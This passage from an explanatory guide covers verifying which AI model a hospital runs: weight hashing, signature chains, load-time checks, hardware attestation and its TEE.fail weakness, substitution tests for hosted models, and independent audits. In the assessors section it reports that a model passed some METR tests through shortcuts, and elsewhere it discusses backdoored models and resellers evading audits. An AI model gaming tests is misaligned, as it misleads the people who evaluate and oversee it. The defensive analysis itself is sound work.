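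If the environment is fixed and the rebuild should match exactly, even one altered weight produces a different hash, so the verifier doesn't need a threshold or a theory of how the attacker might behave. A statistical comparison can still help show where two files differ, but passing it is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the model.

### Why spot checks save so little

A verifier could also rebuild a random sample of the file and require exact matches there. Suppose a file has 10,000 units and someone has altered 10 of them. A single random check misses the altered units with probability 9,990/10,000, or 0.999. If every check is an independent random pick, the chance that 3,000 checks all miss is

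0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

which leaves a 95% chance of hitting at least one. A verifier who never checks the same unit twice does a little better. About 2,590 checks then give 95%, and 3,000 give about 97%. Either way, the verifier has to check over a quarter of the file.

The fewer units an attacker alters, the more the verifier must check. If one unit in 10,000 is altered, the verifier must check 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million units of the size llama.cpp uses, and if an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would need roughly 810,000 checks for the same chance. Each check also requires the matching part of the original weights. If the developer signed only one hash of the whole original file, the verifier has to download the whole file to confirm that any part is genuine. Rebuilding the entire copy is then usually simpler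 than sampling it.

### Fine-tunes, adapters and merges

Fine-tuning, like compression, derives a new model from a signed one, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the result. Repeating the fine-tuning is unlikely to produce the same bits, just as with a full training run, so the hospital has to rely on whoever did it or on someone who watched them do it.

An adapter leaves the original weights alone. It stores a set of changes that software adds when it loads the model:

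weights in use = original weights + adapter's changes

The developer's signature on the original weights remains valid when an adapter is added, and the adapter's maker can sign the adapter, but neither signature covers the combination. An adapter made for version 1 of a model might load without error on version 2 and give poor answers, so its manifest should include the hash of the weights it was made for.

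A merge combines two or more models by arithmetic, for example

merged weights = 0.6 × model A + 0.4 × model B

Valid signatures on two models don't cover a file made by merging them. But a simple merge, unlike fine-tuning, involves no training, so another person can repeat it if the maker records the exact inputs, proportions, software and rounding settings.

### Chains of signatures

CoSAI advises producers to sign each derived model anew, whatever technique they used. If each signed statement includes the hash of the model that went in and the hash of the model that came out, a consumer can follow the links back to the developer. Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes the developer's model on referrals, and the volunteer compresses the result:

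| Step | Signer | Hash going in | Hash coming out | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Developer | None | 7c1e | The developer's signature |
| Fine-tuning | Software company | 7c1e | b40a | The company's signature, but not whether the training happened as described |
| Compression | Volunteer | b40a | e593 | The signature and, with the recorded inputs, the conversion itself |

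The hospital computes the hash of its file and gets e593. The volunteer's statement traces e593 to b40a, and the company's statement traces b40a to 7c1e, which the developer signed. If the volunteer had started from some other model, repeating the conversion from b40a would give a hash other than e593.

The fine-tuning step is much harder to confirm. The company could take a backdoored model from elsewhere and sign a false statement that it started from 7c1e, and all the hashes in the chain would still match. Anyone relying on a chain therefore has to trust every signer of a step that nobody can repeat.

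Some links will be missing because few producers sign anything. CoSAI recommends that software still verify as much of the chain as it can. For example, if the company never signed its model, the hospital could still confirm that the volunteer compressed it faithfully. The hospital should record that the link to the developer is unverified, so that nobody later mistakes two good signatures for a complete chain.

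Some files should also stay the same from one step to the next. Fine-tuning on referrals rarely requires a new vocabulary, so if the tokenizer's hash changes at that step, the company should explain why. Comparing the hashes would detect a tokenizer that someone altered partway along the chain, but not one altered before the first signed release.

Researchers are also trying to establish a model's ancestry from its weights, which would help where signatures are missing or false. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares how a model's knowledge and parameters changed together during fine-tuning. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) looks for patterns that survive later training, but warns that models with no common ancestor can share some of them, so its score has to separate shared patterns from those specific to one model. *LineageMark*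 (2026) has each contributor embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies them, so it can't help with models already released without one.

These methods might catch a company that lied about which model it started from, but they can't show that the company's changes were harmless, because a backdoored version of the developer's model is still derived from that model.

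## Verifying a model as it loads and while it serves

Once the hospital has a signed manifest it trusts, it needs a way to compare the model with the manifest and refuse to run a model that doesn't match. A manual check on the day of the download isn't enough, because the file then sits on the server for months, and anyone who can write to the disk could replace it.

### Where a check can sit

Large organisations often run models on a cluster, a group of servers that share work under the control of a program such as Kubernetes. A model on its way into service there passes several points where software can check it:

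| Point | What a check can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A file that someone altered at the distributor or on the way | Changes to the local copy afterwards |
| Admission to the cluster | A request to run a model that nobody approved | A file that differs from the one in the request |
| Just before loading | Changes to the local copy since the download | Changes between the check and the loading |
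| During operation | Later changes to the stored file | Harm done before the next check |

A Kubernetes admission controller seems like the natural place to verify a model. When someone asks Kubernetes to start a program, the controller checks the request against the organisation's rules and can refuse it. This works well for container images because the request can identify an image by its hash, and Kubernetes then fetches exactly that image.

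Models usually arrive by another route. KServe, a widely used add-on for running models on Kubernetes, starts a helper program called the storage initializer, which downloads the weights from online storage or Hugging Face. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin points out that this download happens after admission. The controller approves the file's address, but nothing checks the file itself at that stage. Looking up the file's hash in advance wouldn't solve this, because someone could change the file before the download starts.

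Kliukovkin has proposed that the storage initializer check the model, since it handles every byte it downloads. The operator would give it an expected hash, a list of accepted signers, or both. Only one exact model can match a hash. If the operator lists only signers, an attacker could substitute a different model from the same producer, so the proposal also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version. In strict mode, a missing signature blocks the model, as a wrong hash does, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. A milder mode, which Kliukovkin recommends only during a transition, records a warning and starts the model anyway. As of July 2026, the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal.

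The proposal left open whether to hash the model during the download or afterwards. Kliukovkin timed both, using files the size of real models:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing in a separate pass added 7% for the smaller file and 53% for the larger one. The larger file didn't fit in the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the program had to read it all from disk again. The test disk was fairly slow, and faster storage might leave the processor less time to keep up. The timings exclude the signature check.

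### The gap between checking and loading

Suppose a start-up script on the hospital's server hashes the model file, finds that it matches the manifest and starts llama.cpp, which then opens the file again. If an intruder replaced the file after the script hashed it but before llama.cpp opened it, llama.cpp would load the replacement. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The gap is brief here but lasts for months if the hospital checks the file only at download.

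Kliukovkin's design has a similar gap. The storage initializer checks the model once and leaves it in a storage area that other programs in the same deployment may be able to change. If the model server crashes and restarts, it can load the files again without a new check. Hashing during the download therefore leaves the longest gap between checking the model and loading it, although it adds the least overhead.

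The hospital can narrow the gap by storing the model where ordinary accounts, including the one that runs llama.cpp, can read it but not write to it. Linux's fs-verity feature makes a file read-only and checks each block against a Merkle tree as the system reads it from disk. An intruder with full administrator rights could get around both measures, for example by pointing llama.cpp at another file.

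Two papers from October 2025 check models closer to the moment of use by hashing on the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a library that hashes the weights in the GPU's memory and compares the result with a signed value. This would detect any change made before that check, including one by an employee with access to the disk. The paper cites the case of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models.

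The fastest version of Sentry ran 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The gain was largest with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the gain on the same GPU was at most about 30-fold. The comparison overstates the GPU's advantage because the baseline hashed each model as one long stream, while the model-signing program can hash several chunks at once. GPU hashing is most useful in systems that load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the main processor.

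Sentry was tested only on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and its model check covers only the weights, not the tokenizer or chat template. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the check is secure, since an intruder who controls it could make the software report success for any model.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, try to remove that assumption by running the check and the model inside the same hardware-protected area. The paper is mostly a design, and its hardware protection depends on a future Intel technology. The claimed time of under a millisecond to check a gigabyte can't include moving the data to the GPU, which would take about 30 milliseconds over the 32-gigabyte-per-second connection described. The sample code also hashes the file and then loads it from disk a second time, so the file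 could change between the two reads, whereas a safe loader has to use the same bytes that it hashed.

After the model starts, software can keep rehashing the stored file to catch a change before the next restart. Kliukovkin mentions a Kubernetes tool with a prototype of this. Rehashing doesn't check the copy in memory.

### Proving what a remote server is running

Remote attestation lets a customer check a server without relying on its administrators. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an isolated area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that recent NVIDIA hardware extends this protection to the GPU and its link with the main processor.

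Suppose the hospital rents a server from a cloud company and wants to know which model is running there. The hardware hashes the software as it starts, and the result is called a measurement. The software then hashes the weights it has loaded. The hospital sends a random number, the challenge, and gets back roughly

evidence = Sign(chip's key, measurement ‖ hash of weights ‖ challenge)

The hospital checks that the chip's key traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches software the hospital has approved, and that the hash of the weights matches the developer's manifest. It also checks that the evidence includes the challenge it just sent, because otherwise somebody could replay old evidence.

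The hardware measures the server software, which in turn reports the hash of the weights, so the hospital has to trust the server code before it can trust the hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) deals with this by running secret weights on an open-source server, so customers can inspect the code even though they can't see the weights.

If everything matches, the hospital has good evidence that approved software started in a genuine TEE and loaded the right model. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws, or that nobody has exploited one since it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's design, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the hardware vendor.

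Attestation thus replaces some trust in the cloud company with trust in chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech developed an attack, TEE.fail, that undermines this trust. The attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracts secret keys, including those that sign attestations. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no TEE protection while NVIDIA's attestation still appears valid. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release mitigations.

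TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, which most intruders lack but the cloud provider has. Attestation therefore gives strong assurance against remote attackers but weaker assurance against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.

The slowdown is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The hospital gains less from attestation on a server in its own building, because it already controls the machine.

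### Weights that unlock only on approved hardware

Developers can use the same evidence to control what customers do with a model. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The standard is for developers who want to send secret weights to a customer's own servers without letting the customer copy them.

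The developer encrypts the weights and signs a manifest that lists the software allowed to use them. When the customer's server starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. It returns evidence that covers the challenge, a measurement of its software and a fresh public key. If the evidence satisfies the manifest, the broker encrypts the model's key with that public key so that only that server can read it. Someone who copied the server's evidence would be unable to decrypt the model's key.

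OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, it runs the broker and the server in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the software follows the standard, but not that any real chip protects the weights.

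The standard's own documentation includes the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, in which Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes a run where the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. Siddique notes that both measurements were synthetic and that an approved measurement doesn't make software safe. For example, if the approved server has a function that exports the weights, that function still works after attestation.

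WCM can link its manifest to an OMS signature, so a customer could also confirm who published the weights. But its main purpose is to protect the developer, and it makes the customer dependent in a new way. The server must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key. A hospital that used such a model to sort referrals would need the key broker to stay online and in business.

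### Signed answers from hosted models

Suppose the hospital also pays for a hosted model to use when its own server is down. It sends referrals over the network and gets answers back, so it has no model file to hash. The provider could switch to a smaller or more heavily compressed model to save money, and the hospital might not notice.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers sign every answer. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In this scheme, the provider signs a record containing hashes of the prompt, the answer and the model's weights, along with the time and a number it never reuses. The hospital fetches the provider's public key, rebuilds the record from the answer it received and checks the signature. It also rejects answers that are too old or that repeat a number.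 Further signed records link the answer to the deployment, the weights and the training data.

The signature would reveal whether an intermediary had changed "urgent" to "routine" after the provider signed the answer. It would also stop the provider from denying what its system returned, which could matter after an accident. But it can't show that the provider used the right model. A dishonest provider could run a cheap model, put the expensive model's hash in the record and sign it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) calls such a record "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". *AEX* (2026), another proposal for signing answers, lists exact weights and hidden prompts among the things it doesn't prove.

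Sharif's scheme allows for hardware attestation, which would help if a TEE held the signing key and used it only to sign answers from the attested model. As written, the scheme also relies on an elliptic-curve signature, which is risky after the cryptography findings of December 2026. It was one person's draft, not an adopted standard, with a stated expiry date of 2 October 2026.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly. It could in principle remove the need to trust the provider or the chip maker, and it can keep the weights secret, but it still takes too much computation for routine use. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to prove the work as a fast commercial setup took to process the prompt. That system also proved the result of a simplified, whole-number version of the model, whose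 answers can differ from those of the version the provider runs.

### Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

The hospital can also test the hosted model from outside by comparing its answers with those of the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an early audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the reference weights. Such deviations need not be fraudulent, because providers also change settings and software for ordinary reasons. A good test therefore has to detect a different model without flagging those changes.

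Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, have the best published results for complete substitution. Their test uses facts so obscure that models differ on them, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The auditor puts many such questions to the developer's official service and keeps those that it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Depending on the model, this left between 105 and 681 questions. The auditor then asks the official service again to see how often it disagrees with itself, and sets a cautious upper limit on that rate, p₀. Finally, the auditor asks the suspect service the same questions and counts the mismatches, k, among n usable answers. The test computes

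p = Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

which is the chance of at least that many mismatches if the suspect service disagreed at the rate p₀. If p is below 0.05, the test flags the service. For example, with 200 answers and a p₀ of 5%, about 10 mismatches would be normal. Twelve or more would occur about 30% of the time, so the test would pass a service with 12. Twenty or more would occur about 0.3% of the time, so it would flag a service with 20.

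Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 hosted models, with every pairing in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. The test detected all 155 substitutions. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model, or in 28 later trials on an expanded set of models. With only 44 trials in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%, at 95% confidence. An audit cost at most $0.67, not counting the work of preparing the questions.

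The test didn't flag any of nine services that ran compressed versions of the right model. This suits an auditor looking for fraud, because honest providers also compress models. It is less helpful to the hospital, since compression could make the model worse at sorting referrals. Other tests can miss compression too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether compression is detected depends on both the question and the model. The hospital would do better to test the service on a set of its own referrals with known answers and see whether accuracy falls.

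Fang and colleagues also audited resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. They flagged 7 of 28 services, 6 of which claimed to run Anthropic's Claude. A flag shows that a service's answers differ from the official ones, but it doesn't prove that the reseller cheated.

A provider can make cheating harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, the substitute had to handle between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before the test caught it 95% of the time.

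Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. It works only for open-weight models, because the auditor runs a genuine copy to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers may make the model's word choice more or less random, which shifts all the scores together. The test adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers with z above 3. It flags the service if the count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under a range of ordinary settings.

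On 26 ordinary services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, the test caught the substitute only 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. That substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. Missing such a substitution could matter to the hospital if the newer release had fixed a fault with children's referrals.

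False alarms also add up over repeated audits. The highest false-alarm rate that Mei and colleagues measured was 6.9%. At that rate, an honest service audited monthly would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the results were independent. Most services had far lower rates, but the hospital should still repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

A dishonest reseller might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, acknowledge this weakness in their test, which repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. For this reason, Fang and colleagues make their questions easy to replace and reword, though they don't claim security against a reseller who recognises all of them.

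Tests like these also need a genuine model to compare against. For an open-weight model, the hospital can run a verified copy. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service, so the hospital can check a reseller against it but cannot independently check the developer. It can compare the developer's answers with earlier ones, but a difference might reflect an update. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 official services after about six months, the answers from one service, GLM-5, differed from its original answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

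## What independent assessors examine and how much they can vouch for

The checks described so far can confirm which model the hospital is running, but not whether that model sorts referrals well or whether its developer keeps the signing keys secure. An independent assessor can examine things that a customer can't reach or lacks the skill to judge. How far the hospital can rely on the assessor's findings depends on what the assessor looked at, how long they had and who paid them.

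### The model, its maker and the system around it

An assessor can test a model's behaviour by giving it inputs and scoring the answers. For the hospital, the inputs might be a thousand past referrals that radiologists have already sorted. An assessor can also examine the producer's security, including who can publish a release, where the company keeps its keys, and what staff do when a password leaks. Or the assessor can look at the deployed system, which includes the hospital's prompt and wrapper code, the screen on which staff read the result, and how they act on it.

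A good result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call judging the whole by a part an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one that it runs elsewhere. The company may change a prompt, filter or tool after the test without changing the weights. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when the hospital's model is accurate but the wrapper cuts off long referrals just before the sentence about the weak arm. A company may also protect its public service well while leaving its stored weights exposed.

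Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, which makes sense for a developer with dozens of models, some of which it never releases. But much of the hospital's risk comes from a compressed file from a volunteer and code that its own engineers wrote, and no audit of the developer covers either.

### Evaluations, audits, certificates and legal checks

People use the names of different assessments loosely, but the assessors do different work:

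| Form | What the assessor does | Would it notice a tampered file? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Runs tests on a model or system | Only if the change affects an answer in the test |
| Audit | Compares a company's claims and practices with set criteria, using records, interviews and sometimes tests | It may find weaknesses that would allow tampering, but not a particular altered file unless the auditor compares hashes |
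| Certification | Confirms that an organisation or product meets a published standard | Rarely, because management standards concern procedures and not individual releases |
| Conformity assessment | Checks that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it | Only if the check includes the exact file, and not if the tampering happens afterwards |

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep improving its procedures. A certificate shows that an outside body found such procedures in place, but not that a particular model works. ISO/IEC 27001 is a similar standard for information security.

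The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed SOC 2. Many companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", but the examination results in an accountant's report rather than a certification. According to TechInformed, the report covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

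None of these assessments replaces the hash check. An assessor who never computes the hash of the hospital's file will find tampering only by luck, however thorough the rest of the assessment is.

An evaluation has a statistical limit too. Suppose an assessor tests the model on 300 urgent referrals and it classifies every one correctly. If the model really misses a fraction p of urgent cases, the chance of a perfect score is

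(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The perfect score therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that the model misses one urgent case in a hundred. A department with 50 urgent referrals a week would then miss one every two weeks. Even this estimate holds only for referrals like those in the test, and a planted backdoor that waits for a rare trigger escapes it altogether.

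### Four levels of assurance

Two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model over the network, some internal information, and the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
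| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
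| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

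At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor also checks that the model being audited is the one customers receive, which makes AAL-2 the lowest level likely to expose a swapped model. An AAL-3 auditor would detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should satisfy a reader who assumes that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 being used for treaties between rival countries.

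They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

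AAL-4, the highest level, relies partly on hardware attestation, which the TEE.fail attack defeated using physical access to a server. An audited company has that access. The proposal partly addresses this by having inspectors take sample chips apart to look for tampering, but the attack is still a reason to doubt that AAL-4 is close to achievable.

The scheme also provides little information about smaller producers. Even the cheapest level costs far more than a volunteer who compresses models could afford, so the hospital is unlikely to find an AAL rating for the file it wants.

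### What "tested by a third party" can mean

Developers often announce that outsiders have tested a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes three purposes for such testing in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. Rerunning tests can reveal coding mistakes, or scores that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. If the assessor downloads the public release instead of accepting a copy from the developer, rerunning the tests can also reveal that the public release behaves differently from the developer's copy.

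To test robustness, the assessor chooses different methods from the developer's, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. This can expose faults that the developer never thought to test for and that confirmation may also miss. In supplementation, outsiders add skills or staff to the developer's own testing, perhaps in a specialised field such as biology. This may be valuable, but the assessor is then helping to produce the evidence, so somebody else still needs to judge it.

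A test result also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let a model carry out a task. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish work it never completes in a simpler one. The amount of computation matters too. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

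A score can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by using shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

OpenAI therefore asks assessors to report the claim they are testing, the model and its settings, the tools, the harness, the safeguards, the budget, and how they checked for shortcuts and other distortions. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, because it covers how to assess OpenAI's own products and asks assessors to include its Codex software as a baseline. Still, a report with these details is easier for anyone to challenge. For the hospital, the advice means testing the 4-bit file with the hospital's own template, wrapper and version of llama.cpp. A high score for the original 16-bit model on neatly typed referrals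 would be weak evidence about that combination.

### Tying a finding to a file

An assessor who reports testing "Model X" could mean the original weights, a compressed copy or last month's version. The report should therefore include the hash of the signed manifest for everything tested, and the hospital should compare it with the hash of what its server loads.

Software can make this comparison if the assessor signs a short summary. The SLSA project, whose build levels appeared earlier, defines a format called the verification summary attestation. It was designed for checks on builds, but an assessor could use the same kind of statement for a test of accuracy. For the hospital's model, the main contents might be:

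| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of the manifest |
| Verifier | The testing company's identity |
| Time of verification | 3 November 2026, 14:00 UTC |
| Policy | The hash of a document that sets out the tests and the pass mark |
| Evidence | The hashes of the test report and any build records examined |
| Result | Passed |

The hospital's server can then refuse any model unless it has a summary that matches the model's hash, comes from an accepted verifier, refers to the right policy and records a pass. The hospital has to trust the verifier's judgement and the security of its signing key.

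Any update changes the hash, so the old finding no longer applies. This rule is practical for the hospital because its model changes only when an engineer installs a new file. The hospital needs to retest after each update, though it might repeat only part of the test for a small correction.

Findings about a hosted model are harder to keep current. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status automatically when one of them changes materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. Replacing a safety filter probably should require a new audit and correcting a spelling mistake probably shouldn't, but many updates are harder to classify.

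They also suggest checking different things at different intervals. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine its decisions after each major release or incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. The hospital needs repeated checks too, even if its file never changes, because doctors may adopt a new referral form or start referring different kinds of patients. Setting a maximum age for each summary would force a fresh test.

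### Audited companies that attackers breached

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers accepted as proof of a website's identity. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, an independent auditor checked the company every year against a European standard. In 2011, an intruder issued 531 fraudulent certificates through its systems, including one that covered Google's websites. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that traces of the intruder went back to June, nearly three months before anyone revoked the Google certificate.

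Attackers used the false certificates to intercept the internet traffic of people in Iran. The usual figure of up to 300,000 victims is a rough estimate, because investigators derived it from records of browsers checking with DigiNotar whether a certificate was still valid.

According to CIO, the security firm Fox-IT found in its final report that DigiNotar had not strictly enforced the boundaries of 24 internal network segments and that its firewall had many exceptions. People expect a security audit to find basic faults like these. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

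PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008), which had audited DigiNotar under a separate scheme, warned that it might have missed errors or fraud and that later changes could invalidate its conclusions. It also did not say whether DigiNotar's services suited any customer's purpose. A browser maker that saw only the certificate would have missed those warnings.

LiteLLM's website was advertising SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification when attackers published malicious versions of its library in March 2026, TechInformed found. LiteLLM had obtained the certifications through Delve, a compliance company. Digital Today reports allegations that Delve generated fake data and used auditors who carried out only formal reviews. Delve's founder denied the allegations. One could therefore have blamed the March attack on poor certification.

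That explanation is harder to apply to what happened next. LiteLLM dropped Delve, and by early September its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* had announced a new report validated by an independent auditor. On 21 October, LiteLLM says, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. The attacker used the key to steal three GitHub tokens. LiteLLM had noticed the exposed file and removed it but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

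Customers commonly accept a SOC 2 report for about a year, so LiteLLM's was probably still current. An auditor who tested how the company handled leaked keys might have found this key, but auditors usually examine samples and can easily miss one forgotten key. The hospital would need to read the report's scope and dates to learn whether the audit covered that process.

Two breaches show that a recent audit report is poor evidence about a particular release, but not that audits are useless, because nobody can count the attacks that failed after an auditor made a company fix something. Regular monitoring would shorten how long such a fault goes unnoticed, and waiting a day before installing would have kept out the October version as well as the March ones.

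### Who pays the assessor, and who chooses

Specialist AI assessors get most of their money from philanthropy and the developers they assess. They also depend on those developers for access, so an assessor who writes a harsh report may worry about being excluded from assessing the next model.

Brundage and colleagues say that an assessor's pay should never depend on the result, but accept that this rule isn't enough if the assessor hopes for more work. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply to firms that specialise in frontier AI, because they have few possible clients. Insurers or regulators could pay instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund the work. Insurers look especially suitable because they lose money when an assessor understates a risk. But there is little evidence on these alternatives,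 and Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of them.

A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. The allegations against Delve, which may or may not be true, concern this risk. Delve replied that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and that customers can use their own auditors. This does not establish how carefully the auditors examine a company.

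Standard contracts would make shopping around harder, and so would a public body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. In the meantime, the hospital can ask who carried out an audit, who accredited the auditor, what the developer excluded from the audit, and whether the auditor also sells advice to the developer.

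Developers often restrict access, so most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. Companies have good reason to be cautious, since stolen weights or training methods could be worth a great deal. To reduce that risk, auditors can work at the company's offices, use monitored computers or run their tests inside a sealed environment. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a sealed system, but only on small models that were not in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

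If a model's weights are open, any assessor the hospital hires can inspect them without asking permission, but the training data and the developer's internal procedures may still be secret.

Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety assessment at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Small firms may refuse the riskiest work because one lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned. Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would help, and training academics could enlarge the workforce fairly quickly.

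The shortage affects some jobs more than others. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon takes rare expertise, but ordinary security auditing is a mature business, and auditors know how to look for faults like a forgotten key. The hospital's accuracy test needs radiologists to label the referrals and someone who understands statistics, none of whom have to come from an AI safety organisation.

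### What the law requires

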